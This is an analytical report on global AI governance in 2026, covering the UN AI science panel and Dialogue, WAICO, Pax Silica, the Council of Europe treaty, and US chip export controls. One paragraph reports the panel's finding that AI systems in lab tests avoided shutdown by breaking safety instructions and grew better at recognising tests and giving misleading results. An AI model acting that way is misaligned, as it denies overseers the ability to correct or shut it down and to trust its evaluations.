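About 97% of the countries that took a position supported the appointments. But 72 of the UN's 193 members neither voted nor abstained, so the 117 supporters make up about 61% of the membership. Absence doesn't imply opposition, since small missions miss meetings and some countries lose their vote over unpaid dues, but the vote can't establish that the whole world supports the panel.

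The vote count also doesn't reflect how unevenly AI is distributed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. If countries had voted in proportion to that computing power, the appointments would have failed by about three to one. The UN gives every country an equal vote instead, and there are good reasons to do so for a technology that affects everyone. But a limit on frontier AI would have to bind companies under American jurisdiction, and 117 other governments can't bind them.

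Vote totals also don't show why countries voted as they did. Ukraine supported the panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but its delegation abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia. It said the expert was closely linked to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

Whether American opposition matters depends on the task. The panel reviews published research, so it can work without the US government's permission, and two American scientists sit on it in a personal capacity. Inspecting an American data centre or restricting the training of an American model would need the US government's consent.

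### How the panel and the Dialogue work

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the formal title of resolution 79/325, gives the two bodies different jobs.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
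| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share lessons |
| Product | A yearly report, with shorter briefs as needed | A summary that the two co-chairs write |
| Power over policy | None, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive" | None, though speakers may propose what they like |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Time granted so far | Members serve until 11 February 2029 | Two-day sessions in July 2026 and May 2027 |

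The panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. China and the United States each have two members, and Russia has one.

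Neither body has a secure budget. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate. There is a modest standing secretariat, but it depends on other UN offices and donors.

The panel's scientists also have more time than the Dialogue's diplomats. Panel members serve for three years, whereas participants in a July 2026 discussion at Brookings noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution is less clear, because it describes the Dialogue as annual but sets places for only two sessions, Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The panel could therefore change too, despite its members' longer terms.

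The second Dialogue will meet on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because they must lead governments in negotiating "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review. The negotiations will test how much of the present consensus remains when governments have to agree on wording.

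### What the panel found, and why it recommended little

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) noted that the 40 experts had written the preliminary report in three months. CFR pointed out that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves far more time for outside experts to check drafts. AI changes too fast for that schedule, but writing reports more quickly means they are reviewed less thoroughly.

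Members found that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. They cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. They wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that AI systems in laboratory tests had avoided being shut down by breaking safety instructions. They also found that leading models were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. They wrote that the gap between these abilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

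Much of the United Nations report concerns harms that are already occurring, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and chatbots that reinforce users' delusions. The panel also described a divide between countries. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and AI performs poorly in most of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Panel members counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found that these seldom measure real-world effects.

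Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to develop biological agents, but the panel acknowledged that it could not say how large the risk of a deliberate pandemic is. It also reached no firm conclusion on AI's effects on jobs or economy-wide productivity.

The summit declarations had dropped catastrophic risk, but less than five months after the New Delhi summit, a panel with American, Chinese and Russian members put it back into an international document. Governments have not endorsed the panel's report, however. The members speak for themselves, and the report carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government. A negotiator can cite it as evidence but can't claim that the American or Chinese government has accepted it.

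The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) presented the report as a warning that the window for global oversight is closing. The dilemma supports the narrower conclusion that delay is dangerous when a technology moves quickly. It does not show that governments are becoming less willing to agree, and frightening evidence could even make them more willing.

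According to Brookings, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work. They had little choice, since the Assembly had already forbidden prescriptive reports. The restriction helps scientists from rival countries sign the same document and makes it harder for a hostile government to portray the panel as a regulator. It also leaves any action on the panel's findings to a Dialogue that has no power to act.

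The panel still came close to making a recommendation. Members called structured talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", described the existing forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and named a UN-based platform as "one promising option". The wording is mild, but a government that already suspects the UN of overreach is unlikely to read it as neutral science.

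### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised how the panel works. They do not oppose having such a panel, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

The critics object that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The panel also published no declarations of its members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and to keep disclosing them once appointed, but it does not require the disclosures to be published. The panel's secretariat is part of the UN's technology office, which has its own policy aims. The critics stressed that none of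 this is evidence that donors or companies control the panel.

They also objected to the science. The panel's mandate includes recording disagreement, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" without showing where members differed. It warns against relying on developers' own safety assessments but draws on evidence from developers for some claims about what AI can do. The critics questioned why frontier AI and catastrophic risk were so prominent, which they thought reflected the research interests of some leading members. They wanted the panel to publish its methods and its members' interests, and to set out competing views where experts disagree.

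In a brief account of its independence, the panel says that members serve in a personal capacity, that they had full discretion over the content, and that nobody had to endorse every point. This addresses concerns about government influence better than concerns about industry influence. Governments approve the climate panel's main summary line by line, whereas the AI panel's account rules out such approval. But the account is no substitute for publishing members' interests, which the panel could easily do. Britain, which supports the panel, had asked it in February to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreement.

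The panel has no authority except its credibility. Its findings will be less useful as a shared basis for negotiation if American officials can describe it as political, or if developing countries can describe it as serving rich donors.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and the UN counted delegations from 163. Over 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

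Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Over 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

The split arises because few governments have frontier developers to regulate, while nearly all want computing power, skills and a share of AI's benefits. China has sought their support on this point for years, and in February its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Governments that mainly want access also have a reason not to antagonise the two countries that can provide it. The UN's wide membership therefore does not automatically create pressure for limits on frontier AI, even though many members would suffer if something went wrong.

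The United States had voted against the panel in February but still took part, with a small presence at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, according to Brookings. The EU's representative called for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, gave a speech on "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). By then China was also building its own organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai.

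*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements that delegations gave. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while Turkey, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Delegations said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security. The paper argues that, of the recurring themes, only universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, could deliver commitments.

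The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
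- Governments and others must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

The summary settled very little. The co-chairs write it and governments do not adopt it, so "convergence" is the co-chairs' judgement of how far participants agreed. None of the four areas includes a limit on what developers may build, a deadline or a duty to report. Civil society groups had asked for red lines against, among other things, AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*.

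Participants in the Brookings discussion two weeks later had mixed but broadly constructive views. More than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance, while others found the talk abstract and the way forward unclear. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open model causes an incident. On that view, the UN is unlikely to produce an agreement between the two powers, though it can help spread one.

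### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Because both new bodies exclude military AI, governments argue about weapons elsewhere at the UN, mainly in the Assembly's disarmament committee. They regularly hold recorded votes there, so readers can track how individual countries vote over time.

In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to adopt its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained. A year later a resolution calling for consultations in New York passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States again voted in favour and Russia again voted against.

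In December 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which has the largest military budget and had previously voted in favor, joined Russia in voting against. China abstained, as it had in 2023. The totals don't reflect the US shift, because the number of supporters was almost the same as in 2024 and higher than in 2023. Guterres and the head of the Red Cross had called in 2023 for a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026, and in Geneva in July 2026 Guterres was still appealing for controls.

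In December 2025, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, which have by far the most nuclear warheads, both voted against it. Support was much lower than for the resolution on autonomous weapons.

A government can vote against this text and still oppose letting machines make launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear power may accept that principle but refuse to let the General Assembly define it or ask how its command systems work.

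## New organisations and treaties outside the United Nations

A government that can't win agreement among the UN's 193 members can form a smaller group and choose whom to invite, as China and the United States have each done for AI. China led the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and critical minerals. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has drafted a binding AI treaty. The G7 still runs its voluntary process for AI developers.

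Founding an organisation takes more effort than signing a summit declaration, because someone has to pay for offices and staff. Membership is therefore somewhat better evidence of what a government wants than a signature on a declaration. But governments also join organisations to please the sponsor, and a new body can exist for years without doing much, so duties, budgets and ratifications are a better guide than the number of members.

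### How a Chinese initiative became an organisation

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In this short statement of principles, China called for human control of AI, tests that match a system's level of risk, and a larger say for developing countries. It opposed using technological monopolies and exclusive groups to hold other countries back, an obvious reference to American chip restrictions. It also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

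Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China published a 13-point action plan the same day. It covered computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety testing and training for developing countries, and it backed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Xi then promoted the organisation at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that autumn. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting, as Brookings noted.

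According to the Reuters report *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (Bu, Chen and Chen, 2026), 29 countries signed the body's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and no country had formally announced its membership before then. In 2023 China supported talks inside the UN about an institution, but the one it founded three years later is outside the UN and has its headquarters in China.

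### What WAICO's agreement asks of members

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair".

Partner organisations describe its work in more detail. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), from a body that links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, adds technological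 exchanges and joint research.

These are tasks for the organisation, not duties for its members. Neither the ministry nor RCC mentions limits on what members' companies may develop, a duty to report incidents, or inspections. The agreement is a treaty, so it is more formal than a summit declaration, but a treaty can bind governments to very little. Judging by the published descriptions, WAICO is close to the shallow end of the scale.

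The agreement also needs ratification, the step by which a state formally accepts a treaty after signing it. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members. Cao and Sun's Chinese-language report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), also quoted him as saying that China would work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Treaties that create organisations usually take effect after a set number of ratifications, but Guo did not give the number for WAICO. With one ratification among 38 signatories, it is too early to judge the organisation by its work.

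WAICO's link to the UN is looser than China's descriptions might suggest. Any group of states can pledge to respect the UN Charter, and doing so gives the UN no authority over them. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He told the same audience that every nation needed a seat at the table. His endorsement was valuable to China, but it did not make WAICO part of the UN system or formally connect it to the UN's own panel and Dialogue.

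### Who joined, and how many are African

China's Foreign Ministry named representatives of five other founding members: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Reuters also named Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. South Africa and Algeria also signed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* (2026), and so did Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, according to RCC.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. One more country had joined by the time of Guo's statement in November. Of the eight, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats in China signed for the other six. An ambassador's signature is as valid as a minister's, but it suggests that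 the government did not see the signing as a major event.

Participants in the July discussion at Brookings said WAICO had few African members, but Bu and colleagues at Reuters had counted ten among the original 29. Their count is better evidence than a general impression from an anonymous discussion. The participants may have had that impression because none of the five countries that the Foreign Ministry singled out is African. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania bring the African total to at least 13 of the 38 members, or about a third. That is only about a quarter of Africa's 54 countries, so WAICO can't claim to represent the continent.

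The same participants noted that WAICO had no Western members. No G7 country has joined, so China is the only member with companies near the frontier of AI development.

### Display, or help for countries with little AI of their own

The harshest description of WAICO in the Brookings discussion was that it was "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Participants said few senior figures had signed and its members were mainly large emerging economies. They also thought China had built more capacity in other countries by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises.

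China's case begins with representation for developing countries. A commentary in the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued that these countries have too little say in AI governance, that existing governance is badly fragmented and that rules lag far behind the technology. The newspaper's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) presented China's quick ratification as proof that it intends to act. Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Chinese officials contrast a partner that helps countries build their own AI with an exclusive club of rich countries.

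The complaint about representation is fair, since most developing countries have no place in the G7 or the OECD. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reported that Ethiopia's innovation ministry linked membership to the country's wider plans for digital transformation. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia with AI capacity-building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

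China's complaint about fragmentation is harder to accept because China founded another organisation, WAICO. Many of WAICO's members already belong to the UN bodies that China supports, and some of their foreign ministries have very few AI staff to cover both.

The critics' point about open models means that China already gives poorer countries something useful, but anyone can download those models without joining WAICO. The organisation will need to offer more, such as computing power, training places or money, and China has announced no budget in its accounts of the signing. At the July conference, China's planning agency published an AI cooperation plan covering eight areas, along with a collection of successful uses from more than 20 countries. The plan could give WAICO some content, although success stories alone, like those collected in New Delhi, do not commit anyone to act.

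### Pax Silica and its small fund

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, which between them cover chips, chipmaking materials and other parts of the supply chain. They agreed to work together on "strategic stacks", the declaration's term for the layers of industry from minerals to finished AI systems. The grouping responds to China's hold over several of those layers, above all the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

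Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, presumably because many governments do not recognise it as a state. More than a dozen "affiliate" countries also took part.

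The summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. The United States and 34 other countries signed it. It drew more signatures than the Pax Silica declaration, probably because supporting growth in general commits a country to less than joining an American supply-chain group does. The two lists of signatories are easy to confuse, but the total of 35 applies only to the joint statement.

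Pax Silica has offered more money than WAICO, but the sum is small. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, so the programme would cost at most $150 million, while a single advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion. The money comes from the Pax Fund, which reuses part of a fund that Congress created under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

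The first project is a digital system to record where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and to speed up their shipment. It would connect to the systems that customs offices, ports and shippers already use. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it, and other members may adopt it if the trial works.

Participants in the Brookings discussion were sceptical about Pax Silica too. Several asked what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap, and thought its funding did not match its ambitions. Many members apparently want a promise of continued access to American frontier models, having become nervous after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. If access is the main attraction for Pax Silica's members as well as WAICO's, both powers are competing to supply the same countries rather than asking them to take on obligations.

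### One confirmed member of both groups

Official statements and news reports name at least 25 of WAICO's 38 members. Of these, only Kazakhstan is also a named signatory of Pax Silica. The overlap could be slightly larger, since about a dozen WAICO members remain unnamed.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and neither group appears to have objected. The day after signing, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that he appreciated China's leadership and that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Kazakhstan has large mineral deposits that American allies want, and it shares long borders with China and Russia, so it has good reason to keep good relations with all of these countries.

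Other countries have joined arrangements on different sides. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. Brazil was a partner country at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO a month later. Governments like these may be hedging rather than choosing a side.

Most countries also belong to neither AI bloc. Even if every EU member counts as part of Pax Silica, more than 100 UN members are in neither group. The New Delhi declaration was endorsed by 89 countries, including the United States and China. Both blocs are much smaller, and each excludes the rival power, whose agreement would matter most to it.

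### The Council of Europe's binding treaty

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) described it as the first legally binding global treaty on AI. The United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Andorra, San Marino, Moldova, Georgia and the EU signed that day.

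The convention goes well beyond the principles of a summit text. Each party must ensure that its public sector's use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess risks, give people harmed by AI a way to complain, and consider whether to ban uses incompatible with those values. Parties must also report to one another within two years of joining and regularly after that. Outsiders could therefore judge, at least in part, whether a government had met its obligations.

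Four exemptions narrow this considerably:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although it must still respect international law.
- Research and development are outside it until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy.
- For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures".

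The last two matter most for frontier AI. A company could train a highly dangerous model and test it internally, and most of the convention's duties would not apply. Once the model was on sale, a government could still choose lighter measures for the company than for its own agencies. The negotiators wrote the convention mainly to protect people from discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions by AI systems, and it is much better suited to those harms than to a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

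The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists further signatures by Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025, Liechtenstein later that month, Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June 2026. The convention has at least 16 signatories. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the database gives no date for the convention to take effect there.

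The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The EU also acts for its 27 members on this subject, so the three will probably have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway or Moldova. The convention will enter into force at least three months after it has enough ratifications.

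The United States looks unlikely to ratify the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Biden administration signed it, but the Trump administration has since rejected global governance of AI. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share its members' values, which does little to encourage a one-party state to join. If the convention, the most demanding international agreement on AI so far, takes effect, it will therefore probably do so without the United States or China, the two countries that build frontier models.

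### The Hiroshima process continues without the leaders

The G7's Hiroshima process sets voluntary commitments for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the process's code of conduct. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they identify risks, test models, protect them from theft and report problems, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

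This reporting provides modest accountability. Readers can compare companies' answers with each other and with what the companies later do, but nobody checks the answers before publication, and participation is voluntary. More than 50 countries support the process through a "Friends Group" that Japan started in 2024.

Officials updated the framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The new version draws on more data sources, and its backers are trying to get more companies and governments to use the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents. A shared classification would be useful because regulators can't compare incidents across countries if each country defines them differently.

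A month later at Évian, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations without mentioning the Hiroshima process. They made commitments on children's online safety and discussed AI supply chains, AI infrastructure and the sharing of information on AI incidents.

The omission is weak evidence that cooperation is narrowing, because leaders leave most technical work out of their statements and the update shows that officials had not abandoned the process. It still matters, because the leaders endorsed the principles and the code in 2023, and companies take voluntary commitments more seriously when heads of government ask about them. The more likely danger is that the framework survives only as a form that the same 20 or so organisations fill in each year and nobody senior reads.

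### Do separate blocs make a common agreement harder?

The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Members or signatories | United States | China | Legal form | What it requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 | No | Yes | Treaty | No duties in official summaries | China has ratified; still being set up |
| Pax Silica | 24 | Yes | No | Non-binding declaration | Nothing enforceable | First funding call in July |
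| Council of Europe convention | At least 16 | Signed only | No | Treaty | Protection of rights, with regular reports | EU has ratified; waiting for others |
| Hiroshima process | G7, plus a wider Friends Group | Yes | No | Voluntary code | Companies may publish reports | Updated in May |

None of the four has both the United States and China as members. Some participants in the Brookings discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO could reinforce the view that AI governance is a contest between two camps. The worry has a practical basis because WAICO intends to harmonise technical standards among its members. Participants also thought countries might split over standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If each camp adopts its own tests and definitions, negotiators of a common agreement will first have to reconcile them, and companies that have built products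 around one set will resist changing.

A country that depends on China for cheap models and training, or on the United States for chips, will hesitate to demand that its supplier accept limits. Pax Silica and WAICO could therefore also weaken the pressure that other governments might put on the two powers. But that pressure is already weak, and smaller countries depended on foreign AI before either group existed.

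On a more hopeful reading, these groups give governments skills and habits that a wider agreement will need. Officials who have learned to assess AI systems can take part in negotiations about them. Companies that already answer the Hiroshima questions would find a compulsory version easier to accept. Pax Silica's tracking system might even make a limit on very large AI training runs easier to verify, by showing governments where advanced chips had gone. But its designers want it to speed up trade among partners, and China would have no reason to trust records that an American-led group controlled.

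The hopeful reading has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union led hostile military alliances in the 1960s, yet they drafted most of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then brought many of their allies into it. Rival groups can make an agreement easier to spread once their leaders want one. WAICO and Pax Silica are much looser than those alliances, so Beijing and Washington could not bring their members into an agreement in the same way, but Chinese and American companies matter most for frontier AI. The two governments also agreed on direct talks two months after WAICO was founded.

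WAICO and Pax Silica have probably done less harm so far than their critics suggest, and less good than their sponsors suggest, because they are new and require little of their members. Neither appears to contain any firm duties, so they are also weak evidence that narrow deals are replacing broad rules. Only the Council of Europe's convention has duties that an outsider could check, and it is the arrangement the two powers are least likely to join.

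A lasting split would probably show first in standards. For now, the two sides describe AI's dangers in similar terms. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that Chinese law uses the same broad risk categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. If WAICO builds its tests on those categories, its work could later fit into a common agreement, even if no Western government joins the organisation.

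## Export controls on chips and AI models

Export controls have much more force than membership of WAICO or Pax Silica, because a company that breaks them can face large fines and its managers can go to prison. If any American policy has made an agreement with China less likely, it is probably these controls.

### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

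TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800. The rules can also cover a smaller chip with a lower TPP if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre. Otherwise a buyer could get round the threshold by linking many small chips.

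Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the threshold to a controlled destination. BIS can refuse applications by default, judge each one on its merits, or exempt some buyers from the requirement. Officials can therefore loosen a control a great deal without changing the threshold.

Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines. The October 2022 controls extended this authority to some foreign-made AI chips and to goods for Chinese supercomputers, according to Converge Digest's summary.

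A Chinese company can order chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia, so a buyer's address may not show who owns it. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), exporters have needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Renting computing power was the longest-lasting gap in the controls. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a Malaysian data centre to rent time on chips it could not legally buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called such remote access a "path of least resistance". In January 2026 the House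 of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but the bill had not become law by mid-November.

The rule of 16 November 2026 restricts rented computing by controlling chip sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, a little over a third of the 2,048 chips of similar raw speed that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's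 work across several buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to Chinese companies.

Enforcement depends heavily on what sellers and data centres know about their customers. A Chinese developer that rents computing power through several intermediaries may still gain access to restricted chips, at least for a while.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

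The controls have grown since October 2022, but "in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster put it. They were loosened four times between May 2025 and January 2026.

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped the American companies Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Earlier American controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military uses, whereas these targeted a whole country's ability to build advanced AI.

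Companies found ways round the controls within months. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS had relied too much on connection speed and underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond what the controls were meant to let Chinese factories produce.

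BIS dropped the connection-speed test on 17 October 2023 and extended the controls to more chips and countries. The changes took effect a month later. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) cited press reports that further updates would follow at least once a year. Analysts at the research company Rhodium Group thought the administration assumed it could manage China's reaction "with diplomatic guardrails".

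BIS next expanded the controls on 2 December 2024, in a rule the Federal Register published three days later as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, and extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need special permission to buy American goods. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands for adopting similar controls.

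In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, also put the first American export control on model weights, covering the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) described the scheme as "a global rationing system" with three groups of countries. A small group of close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy none, and dozens of countries in between each had a national cap.

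The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after industry and American allies protested. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. The requirement about Chinese-owned subsidiaries had moved into the diffusion rule, so some companies apparently concluded that the requirement had lapsed. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese firms had used the gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, for their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

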